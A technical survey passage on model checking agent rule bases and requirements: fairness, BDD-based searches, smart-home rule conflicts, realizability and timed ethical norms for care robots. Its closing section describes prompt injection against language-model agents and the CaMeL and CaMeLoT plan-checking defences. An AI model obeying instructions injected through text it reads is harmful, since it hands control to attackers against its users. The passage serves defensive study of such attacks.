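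Checking *fair* → *f* also requires the standard definition of LTL. If every operator contains "for all paths", the constraint GF *q*=1 → GF *p*=1 for the two-rule agent becomes AG AF *q*=1 → AG AF *p*=1. At 1?, the first half is true because *q* never changes, and the second half is false because the agent may never conclude *p*. So *fair* is false there, which makes *fair* → *f* true for any *f*, even a contradiction. The standard definition evaluates the constraint on each path separately, so it excludes only the unfair path and tests *f* on the others.

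### When the assumption is justified

A fairness assumption is a claim about the program that chooses the next rule. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) explains that a proof under such an assumption covers every implementation that correctly meets the fairness requirement. The proof guarantees nothing about other implementations. *Enabling Preserving Bisimulation Equivalence* (2021) quotes the judgement that "run-of-the-mill implementations tend not to be fair".

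That paper illustrates the danger with Alice, who chooses between two kinds of breakfast every day. Weak and strong fairness would each force her to have both eventually, which rules out her being a vegetarian who always picks jam. *Just Verification of Mutual Exclusion Algorithms with (Non-)Blocking and (Non-)Atomic Registers* likewise warns that even weak fairness may exclude real runs of a system. If one of those runs contains the fault, the check will miss it.

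All three works discuss a weaker assumption called justness. Roughly, if some parts of a system are ready to take a step together, at least one of them will eventually take part in some step. Justness is useful for programs whose parts run independently, since it prevents a fast part from blocking an unrelated one forever. An agent that applies one rule at a time has only one such part, the rule engine. Justness then requires only that the engine keep applying rules, which it does even if it applies *q* → *q* forever.

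Whether fairness is justified therefore depends on how the engine selects rules. If the engine goes through its rules in a fixed rotation, a rule that stays enabled will still be enabled when its turn comes, so the rotation is weakly fair. It need not be strongly fair, because a rule may be enabled repeatedly but never at its own turn.

In the six-rule example, stability can depend on the order in which the engine applies the rules. If it starts from 1??? and goes through the eight single-assignment rules in the order Qu and Veres list them, each rule changes one variable and the reasoning settles at 0110 within the first rotation. If *b* ∧ *d* → ¬*c* is moved from third place to seventh, just before *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*, the agent is at 0101 at the end of the first rotation. In each later rotation, it goes through 0001, 0011 and 0111 and returns to 0101 before *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d* gets its turn.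 That rule cannot fire because *c* is already false, so the agent loops forever, although a check that assumes strong fairness would classify it as stable.

An engineer can design the engine to be strongly fair. If the engine always applies the enabled rule that was applied least recently, no rule can be passed over infinitely many times in a row while enabled, so the engine is strongly fair. A synchronous engine is also strongly fair, because it applies every enabled rule in every step. Choosing randomly among the enabled rules gives strong fairness with probability 1, but sets no upper limit on how long a rule may wait.

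An engineer who only wants the CTL and LTL formulas to agree can have the engine skip rules that change nothing, such as *q* → *q*, instead of making the assumption. Under interleaving semantics, an agent can remain at an unsettled valuation only by applying such rules, so an engine that skips them changes the valuation in every step until it reaches a settled one. The two formulas then agree on all paths, and the two-rule agent concludes *p* in its first step. The loops in the six- and seven-rule examples remain, because every step in them changes a variable.

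If the engine's behaviour is unknown, the safest check assumes no fairness, since a rule base that passes is stable under any order of rules. If the rule base fails, the counterexample shows which rules the agent would have to keep skipping, and an engineer can then check whether the engine could do that. Assuming fairness for every rule from the start also makes the check harder. Li and colleagues give an example with five constraints of the form GF … → GF …, whose Büchi automaton had more than 300 states and a million transitions.

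## Computing the checks, and what they have found

A model checker decides EF *p* by working backwards. It starts with the states where *p* is true, adds every state that has a step into this set, and repeats until a round leaves the set unchanged. The final set is called a fixed point. The search always ends, since the set only grows and there are finitely many states.

In the rule base *a* → ¬*b* ∧ *c*, ¬*b* → ¬*c*, two rules clash wherever *C*, which stands for *a* ∧ ¬*b*, is true. The search for EF *C* goes as follows:

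| Round | States added | Size of the set |
|---|---|---|
| start | 10?, 100, 101 | 3 |
| 1 | 1??, 1?0, 1?1, 11?, 110, 111 | 9 |
| 2 | none | 9 |

Round 1 adds all the other states with *a* true, because *a* → ¬*b* makes *b* false in the next step. No rule changes *a*, so no state with *a* false can enter the set. EF *C* is therefore true in nine of the 18 states. One of the nine is the initial valuation 1??, so the rule base fails the check for clashes.

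The model checker uses the same search for AG *p*, since AG *p* means ¬EF ¬*p*. For AF *p*, it adds a state only when all of that state's successors are already in the set.

To look for clashes, Qu and Veres test only the reachable states for *C* and skip the backward search. This example has four reachable states.

### Storing sets of states

A program cannot list 10^98 states one by one. Symbolic model checkers such as MCMAS and NuSMV instead represent a set of states by a Boolean function that is true for exactly the states in the set, and store this function as a binary decision diagram (BDD). Rakib (2011), in *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the function (*v*₀ ∨ *v*₁) ∧ *v*₂. Its truth table has eight rows, and a decision tree that checks the three variables in turn has seven tests. Merging identical subtrees and removing tests that do not affect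 the result leaves three tests, one for each variable.

The size of a diagram depends on how regular the set is, and a very large set can have a tiny diagram. With 100 known variables, *a* is true in 2^99 states, but the diagram for the set of these states contains a single test. The model checker also stores the allowed steps as a diagram, with one copy of the variables for the old values and another for the new. It can then compute all the successors or predecessors of a set in one operation. For a fixed order of the variables, every set has exactly one reduced diagram, so the model checker can easily tell whether a round has changed the set.

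The order of the tests greatly affects the size of a diagram. A diagram expressing that 30 variables all keep their old values needs 90 tests if it tests each new value right after the corresponding old one. If it tests all the old values first, it needs 3,221,225,469 tests, because it must have a separate branch for every combination of those values.

A small diagram does not guarantee a quick search either. The rule base that counts in binary takes 2^*n* − 1 steps to settle, and a backward search from its settled valuation takes just as many rounds, even though the diagram stays small in every round.

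### What CTL and LTL checks cost

Rakib gives O(|φ| · (|*S*| + |*T*|)) as the standard bound for checking a CTL formula φ on a system with |*S*| states and |*T*| steps.

An LTL model checker translates the negation of the formula into a Büchi automaton, combines the automaton with the system, and searches for a reachable loop through a final state. The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, so the bound is (|*S*| + |*T*|) · 2^O(|φ|). This is one reason to check stability separately for each variable in LTL. For 352 variables, the model checker builds 352 small automata instead of one automaton for a formula with 352 parts.

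Both bounds depend on the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even deciding whether some run reaches a clash is PSPACE-complete in the size of the rule base, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. BDDs help when the sets of states have a regular structure, but they do not remove the worst case.

### A shortcut for stability

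The CTL stability formula contains a separate AG for each value of each variable, so a rule base with *m* unknown and *n* known variables requires 3*m* + 2*n* backward searches, plus one for the AF in front. Qu and Veres replace them with a procedure that needs only one:

1. Find the set *X* of states whose only step leads back to themselves.
2. Search backwards for the set *Y* of all states that can reach *X*.
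3. Report the rule base as stable if *Y* contains every initial state.

In the six-rule example under synchronous semantics, the reachable states in *X* are 0??? and 0100. Six rounds of backward search add 0111, 0011, 0001, 0101, 11?1 and 1???. Both initial valuations are then in *Y*, so the rule base is stable. Without the rule *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*, the only reachable state in *X* is 0???. No other reachable state leads to it, so 1??? is not in *Y* and the procedure correctly reports instability.

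The procedure tests whether the reasoning can settle, but stability requires that it always settles. The two conditions are equivalent if every state has exactly one successor, as in a synchronous model without clashes. With the clashing rules *b* → *b* and *b* → ¬*b*, the state where *b* is true is in *Y*, so the procedure reports stability even though the agent could stay there forever. Qu and Veres therefore look for clashes while generating the reachable states, and start the stability check only if they find none.

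Qu and Veres note that the shortcut fails under interleaving semantics, where states normally have several successors. In their seven-rule example, the initial state is in *Y* even though the agent can get trapped in a loop. A designer can detect such traps by requiring *Y* to contain every reachable state instead of only the initial ones. In CTL this is AG EF *S*, where *S* is true in the settled valuations. If the agent chooses at random among its enabled rules, giving each a nonzero probability, the formula holds exactly when the reasoning settles with probability 1. The six-rule example passes this test, but the seven-rule example fails it.

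### Extracting a short counterexample

Qu and Veres find the shortest run to a clash by making MCMAS store the reachable states in layers. Layer 0 contains the initial states, and each later layer contains the states first reached after one more step. The program finds the earliest layer with a clash, picks a clashing state in it, and traces predecessors back one layer at a time to an initial state. In the three-variable example, the layers are {0??, 1??}, {101} and {100}. The first clash is in layer 1, and the only predecessor of 101 in layer 0 is 1??, so the counterexample is 1??, 101.

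For instability, the program first finds the loops. It discards the states in *Y*, since they can settle, and looks for groups of states that can all reach one another. In a model without clashes, each such group is a single loop, and no two loops share a state, because a shared state would need two successors. The program then finds the earliest layer that contains a state of the loop and works back from there. For the six-rule example without *b* ∧ *c* → ¬*d*, it would return 1???, 11?1, 0101, followed by the loop 0101, 0001, 0011, 0111.

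### Timings on up to 352 variables

Qu and Veres built both direct checks into MCMAS and compared them with the CTL formulas. For each variable, their program constructs one diagram for the states in which some rule makes it true and another makes it false, so it does not have to go through the pairs of rules individually. These are half of their ten models, with times in seconds:

| Variables | Reachable states | Consistency, CTL | Stability, CTL | Consistency, direct | Stability, direct |
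|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.4 × 10^11 | 0.049 | 1.884 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 160 | 4.3 × 10^40 | 0.310 | 10.381 | < 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 256 | 3.4 × 10^69 | 1.154 | 38.216 | < 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 288 | 1.5 × 10^79 | 0.571 | 19.169 | < 0.001 | 0.066 |
| 352 | 2.7 × 10^98 | 2.242 | 73.112 | < 0.001 | 0.022 |

In the largest model, the shortcut for checking stability is about 3,300 times as fast as checking the formula. This is plausible because the formula contains 735 AG operators for this model. Checking times do not always rise with the number of states. The CTL stability check took half as long for 288 variables as for 256, perhaps because of a better variable order.

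The benchmark is very easy, however. It consists of a chain of 32 variables, in which each rule passes a value to the next variable, and up to ten copies of this chain. The variables in the copies are all known, so their starting values are free. The largest state count is 126 × 2^320, where 2^320 is the number of ways to choose starting values for the 320 copied variables and 126 comes from the original chain. Sets of this kind have small diagrams because each rule connects neighbouring variables. In a robot's rule base, a rule may combine a percept, a planned action and several predictions, so the diagrams may grow much faster.

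Qu and Veres also do not report whether the models passed the checks. Their description suggests that the times for the direct consistency check leave out computing the reachable states, which a robot would also have to do. The results show that the shortcut is much better than the long formula, but not that a robot could check a realistic rule base in milliseconds.

Rakib was more pessimistic after tests with several agents that reason and exchange messages, concluding that a standard model checker was unlikely to handle problems of reasonable size unless the designer reduced the number of choices at each step, for example by specifying the order in which agents apply their rules.

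### The household robot

Qu and Veres illustrate both checks with their household robot that sees something roll across a table. A glass will fall and break unless the robot stops it, but the robot should not try to grab a light effect. The robot can stop the object or do nothing. Its rules are, in words:

- If the object rolls and the robot does not stop it, it falls. If the robot stops it, it does not fall.
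- If it falls, it breaks and becomes useless. If it does not fall, it does not break and does not become useless.
- If the object becomes useless, the robot has acted wrongly.
- Stopping the object means handling it. If the robot handles something that is not real, it has sensed wrongly.

The robot's goals are that the object does not become useless and that both its action and its sensing are proper. The choice is easy if only one of the beliefs "an object is rolling" and "there is no real object" is true. If both are true, each option contradicts a goal. If the robot does nothing, the rules predict in four steps that the object falls, breaks and becomes useless, and that the action was wrong. If the robot stops the object, they predict in two steps that it handles something unreal and has therefore sensed wrongly.

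Qu and Veres call this an inconsistency, although no two rules clash. If the goals are starting values, a rule reverses one of them and the reasoning then settles, so both options would be consistent under the relaxed definition. A designer can turn the contradiction into a clash between rules by adding each goal as a rule whose guard is always true.

The robot resolves the contradiction by consulting more accurate sensors. Under two further rules, it drops the belief that an object is rolling if these sensors do not confirm it, and likewise the belief that there is no real object. The robot can then make the right choice unless the sensors confirm both beliefs.

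This works only if the robot corrects its beliefs before it evaluates its actions, which is the order Qu and Veres prescribe. Suppose the sensors show that no object is rolling, but the robot applies all its rules together while it considers doing nothing. In the first step, one rule withdraws the belief that an object is rolling, and another uses that belief to conclude that the object falls. No later rule withdraws this conclusion, so the robot still predicts a broken glass.

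To show instability, Qu and Veres add two rules that look sensible: "if the object will be useless, stop it" and "if it will not be useless, do not stop it". With a real glass, once the robot plans to stop it, the robot predicts that the glass will not fall, break or become useless, and so drops the plan. It then predicts that the glass will fall, break and become useless, and takes up the plan again. Under synchronous semantics, the plan changes every four steps, forever. The rules never clash, so the check for clashes passes and only the stability check detects the fault.

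### Conflicts and loops in smart homes

Many people now write small rule bases for their homes on platforms such as Samsung's SmartThings and IFTTT, where a user connects a trigger to an action, as in "if the temperature drops below 10 °C, turn on the heater". In *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes*, Huang, Chaki and colleagues (2023) describe a conflict in which one application closes the window because the air conditioning is on, while another opens it to improve the air. They sort detection methods into five groups, one of which is model checking.

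Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan (2026), in *SHACR*, describe a loop in which a heater warms the room until another rule opens a motorised window, the room cools, and the heater comes on again. This loop runs through the physical world, unlike the household robot's circular reasoning, so a model checker can find it only if the model includes how heaters and windows affect temperature.

*TAPInspector* (Yu and Liu, 2021) presents a tool that builds such models automatically from the code or description of apps. The tool turns the rules into a finite-state machine in which a rule fires once each time its trigger and conditions become true. A delayed rule becomes two rules, one that starts a timer and one that acts when the timer runs out. In the model, temperature and humidity change gradually, while light and electric power change at once. To keep the model small, the tool separates groups of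 rules that cannot affect each other and keeps only the numerical values that the rules mention.

The tool then compares the rules in pairs to find suspicious combinations and uses NuSMV to check whether they can cause harm. Yu and Liu wrote 67 properties in LTL or CTL, 37 for safety, 21 for liveness and nine for general kinds of interaction. One requires that the curling iron is never on while the user is out, which in LTL is G ¬(*out* ∧ *iron*). The printed formula lacks the negation, so it would require the user to be out and the iron on at all times. Another requires that every video upload that starts eventually finishes, which in CTL is AG (*uploading* → AF *uploaded*).

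The gradual changes and delays affect the results. If a home has rules to turn the heater on below 10 °C, open the window above 20 °C and turn the heater off above 26 °C, the window opens first. When it is freezing outside, the room may then never reach 26 °C, so the heater stays on. A model in which the temperature jumps straight to its final value would not show this fault. Opposite commands can also be harmless when a delay separates them. For example, one rule may turn a light on when motion is detected, and another may turn it off a minute later. These rules fail only if the platform delays the first command by more than a minute, which is realistic because IFTTT usually takes one to two minutes and sometimes 15.

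Yu and Liu collected 1,108 published apps, 71 from SmartThings and 1,037 from IFTTT, and combined them into 204 groups with an average of 31 rules. The tool found 533 violations. These included 52 plain conflicts, in which two rules give opposite commands at the same time, and 136 cases of duplicated actions. Most of the others involved delays, gradual changes or wrongly connected devices. The counts by category add up to 540 in the paper's table and 531 in its text. They report no separate count of loops.

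These numbers do not measure how common such faults are in real homes, because the groups were partly random combinations of apps, and Yu and Liu also chose settings, some delays and some faulty connections at random. When they examined 30 groups by hand, they found that 88.6 per cent of the tool's reports were correct and that the tool had detected 86.4 per cent of the actual faults. Most errors came from guesses about which device a switch controls.

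Reducing the models greatly shortened the running time. For one set of test apps, the check took 49.3 minutes on the full combined model and 48.2 milliseconds on the reduced ones. Yu and Liu checked another set against liveness properties. That check exceeded the time limit on the full model and took 295.4 milliseconds on the reduced ones.

Detecting plain conflicts does not require a model of the devices. *TapChecker* looks for them with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. Its test set contained 12,514 rules, 10,535 of them from real platforms.

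Marghalani and colleagues use a language model instead. In one of their examples, a robot vacuum cleaner sets off the motion sensor in the hall. Under one rule, motion there means somebody is home, and another rule then unlocks the front door. The rules don't include the fact that a vacuum cleaner can trigger the sensor, so the researchers give the language model a graph of where the devices are and what each can affect. On 203 rules in 70 apartments, the graph raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.59 to 0.79. Adding a few solved examples raised it to 0.95.

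They consider formal checkers well suited to finding direct contradictions between rules, but not sufficient for conflicts that arise through the physical surroundings. Their own experiment suggests that missing information is a large part of the problem, since they kept the same language model and added only the graph. Once someone has recorded that the vacuum cleaner triggers the sensor, a model checker can also find the run that unlocks the door, using the same backward search as for EF *C*.

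## Consistency of the requirements themselves

A rule base determines what an agent does next, and two of its rules can clash during reasoning by giving a variable opposite values. Requirements describe which runs the designer will accept, and the agent need not apply or store them. "If there is smoke, call for help" can be a rule that changes a variable when its guard is true, or a requirement that excludes every run in which there is smoke and no call follows. If two requirements contradict each other, every agent the designer builds fails a check, and each counterexample makes the agent look faulty.

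Three tests can find such problems before there is an agent to check:

- A set of requirements is satisfiable if at least one run meets them all.
- It is realizable if some agent can meet them all whatever its environment does.
- It is non-vacuous if the triggers of its "if … then" requirements can occur in runs that meet them all.

An ordinary LTL model checker can perform the first test. The engineer gives it a transition system in which every valuation can follow every other, and asks it to check the negation of the requirements' conjunction. A counterexample is a run that meets all the requirements. If no such run exists, some satisfiability checkers return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the requirements that is contradictory by itself.

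### What an agent can enforce

For the second test, the designer divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the agent sets. The agent needs a strategy that chooses each output based on what has happened so far and meets the requirements for every sequence of inputs. If there are no inputs, the problem is the same as satisfiability, which is PSPACE-complete for LTL, as *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (2021) notes. Adding inputs makes it a game between the agent and the environment, and the worst-case running time then grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

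Suppose *r* is an input and *g* an output. The formula G (*g* ↔ X *r*) requires each output to match the next input. It is satisfiable, for example by a run on which both are always true. But no agent can enforce it, because the agent has to choose *g* first and the environment can then choose the opposite value for *r*. The formula G (*r* ↔ X *g*) is easy to enforce, since the agent only has to repeat the previous input. *SemML* (2025) uses this second formula to illustrate requests and grants, but its printed lists assign *r* to the system and *g* to the environment, which makes the formula impossible to enforce.

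Realizability also depends on the order of events within a step. According to *Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011), G (*r* ↔ *g*) is realizable if the agent sees the input before it chooses its output, and unrealizable if it has to choose first. A robot designer therefore has to know whether a sensor reading arrives before or after the decision it should influence.

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes an arbiter that must answer requests from two processes for a shared resource, but may grant them only while an input signal *a* is true. The environment can keep *a* false forever, so no arbiter can meet both requirements. A designer can repair the specification by assuming GF *a* and requiring the arbiter to answer requests only if the assumption holds. The arbiter can then serve the two processes in turn whenever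 *a* is true. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) also uses specifications of this form, with guarantees for what the controller can enforce and assumptions about how the environment should behave.

The difference between the first two tests has led to mistakes in verifying systems. *Towards Realizability Checking of Contracts using Theories* (2015) describes student teams that formalised requirements for a system's components and used them to prove three safety requirements for the whole system. Every team completed the proofs, but only one team's component requirements could be implemented. Each of the other teams had written requirements that contradicted each other for certain inputs. A satisfiability check does not rule out such contradictions, because it only tests whether a component can work in some environment.

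### Requests that nobody may grant

Consider three requirements:

1. Every request is granted: G (*request* → F *granted*)
2. Nothing is granted: G ¬*granted*
3. Some request is made: F *request*

No run meets all three requirements. The third requires a request at some step *i*, the first then requires a grant at some step *j* ≥ *i*, and the second forbids that grant. Without the third requirement, the set is satisfiable, but only by runs that contain no request, which satisfy the first requirement vacuously.

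If requests are inputs and grants are outputs, the tests give these results:

| Requirements | Satisfiable | A request can occur | Realizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | no | no | no |
| 1 and 2 | yes | no | no: someone may make a request |
| 1 and 3 | yes | yes | no: perhaps nobody makes one |
| 1 only | yes | yes | yes |

The realizability test finds the contradiction between the first two requirements even without the third. It also shows that the third is an assumption about the environment, because the agent cannot make other people send requests. But if the agent makes the requests, for example when it asks an operator for permission, it can meet the first two requirements by never asking.

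Vacuity can also depend on the agent. As *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) points out, a request-response formula may have no flaw in itself and still hold vacuously for a system in which requests never happen. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) guards against this by adding two conditions. Some run must contain a request, and on some run the responses must eventually stop. The second condition is there because a system that keeps sending responses forever would satisfy the formula whether or not anyone had asked for them. In CTL, the requirement and its two conditions are:

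AG (*request* → AF *granted*) ∧ EF *request* ∧ EF EG ¬*granted*

LTL cannot express the two added conditions, because they state that certain runs exist.

Agents that learn from rewards raise the same problem. A learned policy can satisfy "every request is granted" in all its training episodes because no request occurred in them. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) therefore measures how vacuous a policy's success is, using a version of LTL for runs of fixed length.

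### Real conflicts and mistranslations

Requirements are usually first written in natural language, so a contradiction between formulas may come from the original requirements or from their translation. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a small language model translates requirements into LTL. The tool steers the model towards valid LTL syntax, gives it similar examples, and passes the formulas to the satisfiability checker BLACK. If BLACK finds a contradiction, the tool shows the unsatisfiable core to the engineer and returns it to the model for another attempt.

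They tested it on the three requirements about requests, with six wordings of the second one. In one configuration of the tool, the results were:

| Wording of the second requirement | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted"; "requests are not granted" | G ¬*granted* | real conflict found |
| "no request shall be granted"; "requests shall not be granted" | G ¬*request* | conflict found, caused by the mistranslation |
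| "requests are never granted"; "requests will never be granted" | G ¬*granted*, but with the three formulas joined by "or" | no conflict, since meeting one formula is enough |

BLACK gives the same result for the first two rows, and its output differs only in the core. The core in the second row contains G ¬*request* and F *request*, which contradict each other. The sentences they translate, "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made", are compatible, so an engineer who compares them with the core can see that the translation is wrong.

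The check caught this error only because the set included the third requirement, since G ¬*request* is compatible with the first. The best configuration still mistranslated about one in five single requirements, and the check misses any error that creates no contradiction. Returning the core to the model is also risky because, if the sentences really do conflict, the model can remove the contradiction only by mistranslating one of them.

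### Rules with exceptions

Lawyers, ethicists and carers often state requirements with exceptions. A common format for such requirements is the SLEEC rule, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it expresses. The basic form is "when this happens, do that within so many minutes, unless a condition holds", and the exception may specify a different response. In the checks described here, these rules are the requirements.

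The word "unless" needs a precise meaning. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, read "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, which leaves open what should happen if ψ is true. "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" adds ψ → χ. Their example is a robot that must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The result has three cases:

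- *asked* ∧ *dressed* → *open*
- *asked* ∧ ¬*dressed* ∧ ¬*distressed* → *refuse* ∧ *explain*
- *asked* ∧ ¬*dressed* ∧ *distressed* → *open*

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that this reading makes "unless" an inclusive "or", which causes logical errors in chains of exceptions. The objection applies to "unless" as a free-standing connective, but it does not affect the three cases above, because their conditions exclude each other.

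*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) defines two types of conflict. In one of them, vacuous conflict, a rule's trigger cannot occur in any run that obeys all the rules. For example, one rule may require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request if the user is dressed, while another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. To find such conflicts, Feng and colleagues add the statement that the trigger occurs to the rules and test whether the whole set is satisfiable. The statement "some request is made" has the same role in the LTL example.

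A rule has a situational conflict if some history triggers it and has broken no rule so far, but every continuation of that history breaks at least one rule. The history may come with assumptions about future conditions, such as whether the user will be dressed. The rules do not conflict in most runs, so the simple satisfiability test does not detect the situational conflict.

### A fall and a fire

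Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the example of a care robot that must call emergency support within two minutes if the smoke alarm goes off. If the robot finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes, unless the person refuses, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

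| Minute | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the robot finds the user on the floor, and the user refuses help | no call until after minute 4 |
| 1 | the smoke alarm goes off | a call by minute 3 |

At minute 1, the robot has not broken either rule, but it can no longer obey both. The same happens whenever the alarm goes off within two minutes of the refusal. If it goes off at minute 3, the robot can wait until the ban ends and still call before minute 5.

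Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, show how to search for such dead ends with CTL if time advances in whole units. They build a transition system that allows every possible run and whose states keep track of the deadlines. With *error* for "some requirement has definitively failed", a dead end exists if

EF (¬*error* ∧ AF *error*)

is true. They place this test between satisfiability and the game against the environment. Because it is expensive, their algorithm starts with a few requirements and adds others only when a dead end it has found would break them.

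Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot then always has time to call after the ban ends, which removes the situational conflict. But the rules are still not realizable. Each time the robot detects the user on the floor and the user refuses, a new ban begins. If this happens every minute, the robot can never call, even during a fire. A second exception could solve this by preventing new bans while there is smoke.

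### Why these rules need timed logic

The conflict depends on the deadline. In plain LTL, G (*alarm* → F *call*) is compatible with any ban on calling that eventually ends, because the robot can call afterwards. SLEEC rules therefore need a timed logic rather than plain CTL or LTL. Feng and colleagues translate the rules into a first-order logic in which events have times. The first curtain rule then means that for every request from a dressed user, there is an opening of the curtains at most 30 minutes later. Another method uses a timed process algebra and compares the rules in pairs.

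Contradictions between deadlines can be hard to see. *STLSAT* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an irrigation controller that has to meet two requirements, among others. For every moment up to time 100, the water flow must reach 50 litres a minute at some point 10 to 40 time units later. Whenever the flow reaches 50, it must drop below 5 within 10 units and stay there for another 30. The paper's checker, which works with whole time units, finds these two requirements contradictory. The low period covers 31 consecutive moments, so it fills an entire window in which the flow has to reach 50 at some point. If the flow had to stay low for 29 more units instead of 30, a controller could meet both requirements.

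Whether requirements are judged consistent also depends on the program that checks them. Zamponi and colleagues found that an earlier program, which two of them had helped to develop, accepted some contradictory formulas because it skipped moments at which a conflict would have appeared.

### Twenty situational conflicts

Feng and colleagues tested their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on nine systems, including care robots, a driver-monitoring system and a drone that detects tree diseases. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules for these systems. The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the participants had already reviewed the rules by hand. It found 20 situational conflicts, eight of them in the driver-monitoring system. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions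 the system could measure, which helps explain why the manual review had missed them. The analysis took less than a minute per system.

The tool also found eight redundant rules, two purposes that the rules made impossible, and 38 confirmed cases in which a robot could obey every rule and still cause a harm the participants had named. The participants rejected six more such cases as false alarms. They judged every reported conflict to be genuine, but they also co-authored the paper. A separate group had developed the tool. The total number of confirmed issues is uncertain too, since those in the results table add up to 68, while the abstract gives 62 and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for 233 rules.

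The method can miss conflicts, because it looks for a required action whose whole time window lies within periods when other rules forbid that action. It does not cover "transitive" conflicts, in which no rule directly blocks the required action. New rules can also introduce conflicts into a system that had none. The 2024 test found no situational conflict in the rules for a body sensor network that monitors patients' health. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) modelled such a network with rules for changes of consent, and the tool found a situational conflict. If a patient restricts consent during outdoor monitoring, one rule requires the monitoring to continue and another forbids it.

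The checker also treats the names of actions as meaningless symbols. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) give the example of one rule that requires the agent to mute notifications when the battery is low and another that requires it to send the user a warning. The checker detects no conflict until someone specifies that the two actions are incompatible. In this example the addition came from GPT-4, but the researchers still have people review such additions because language models also generate false ones.

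### Requirements for a robot that dresses people

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, report on requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed. They began with 146 requirements in ordinary language, which some of the team had helped derive from a hazard analysis in an earlier study. They spent ten weeks rewriting these in the structured English of FRET, a NASA tool that translates such sentences into temporal logic. They had to split some requirements and found that others were identical, which left 117 different ones.

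Chakraborty and colleagues then checked realizability separately for each of six categories of requirements, so they did not test for conflicts between categories. FRET divides each category into groups of related requirements and passes them to Kind 2, a model checker. Among the 42 safety requirements, Kind 2 crashed on one group, timed out on two and found four unrealizable. It also timed out several times on the requirements about the team's capabilities and authority. The four unrealizable safety groups all failed at the first step, and three other categories had failures of this kind. The researchers conclude that the requirements specify too little about the robot's initial state. Two categories showed no problems, but one of them contained only one requirement.

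The check also found that one requirement conflicts with two others. The first requires the robot to confirm a command immediately if it is ambiguous or risky. The other two require the robot to use more than one channel of communication before it confirms, one if the spoken command is incomplete and the other if background noise drowns it out. In FRET, "before" means in an earlier step, so if a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot must confirm it in the current step and must also wait. A run can meet all three requirements if users always speak clearly, but the robot cannot make them do so.

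The two requirements about channels must hold with a probability above 0.9. FRET cannot yet check realizability with probabilities, so it ignores them and treats both requirements as absolute. This makes the requirements stricter and can produce false alarms. Here the conflict remains even with the probabilities, because once the robot has to confirm in the current step, the probability that it uses a second channel first is zero.

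Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the first requirement so that the robot must use several channels before it confirms an ambiguous or risky command. They repeated the check but do not report the result. The new wording removes the contradiction, but it no longer requires the robot to confirm anything. A robot that never confirms a command would meet all three requirements, so the designer also needs a requirement that the robot eventually confirm, such as G (*ambiguous* ∨ *risky* → F *confirm*).

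## Temporal specifications for agents built on language models

An agent built on a language model has no rule base to translate. Software around the model sends it text, and the model returns text. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to send an email, the software carries it out. Nobody can list the guards that led the model to this call, so nobody can write its reasoning as a Boolean evolution system. Researchers instead apply temporal formulas to something they can inspect:

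| What takes the place of the rule base | What the model of the agent includes | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| a generated plan | the order of tool calls, branches and loops, and where data come from | what the tools will return |
| a tool policy | one proposed call, its arguments and their origin | the calls before and after it |
| a task life cycle | the stages that each task passes through | whether the result of the task is correct |
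| a log of calls | the calls so far, with their arguments and outputs | what the agent tells the user in ordinary text |
| recorded runs | how often one kind of situation has followed another | any history that the chosen categories leave out |

A shop may require its agent to identify a customer before opening an order. A policy that covers only the current call cannot express this requirement. A log shows whether the agent has identified the customer, and a plan shows, before the agent calls any tool, whether it will.

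### Checking a plan before it runs

In a prompt injection attack, text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions meant to take control of the agent. CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, uses two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts data from it, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against a policy just before making it.

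Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the entire plan before the first call. A policy applied to single calls has trouble with requirements such as "close every ticket you open". It may also reject a plan only at the last step, after the agent has paid for all the earlier ones. Their tool, CaMeLoT, works as follows:

1. It parses the plan and divides it into tool calls, assignments, if-else branches and loops.
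2. It turns each point in the program into a state. At a branch, the transition system can go either way, and at a loop it can do another round or leave. The conditions written in the plan play no part.
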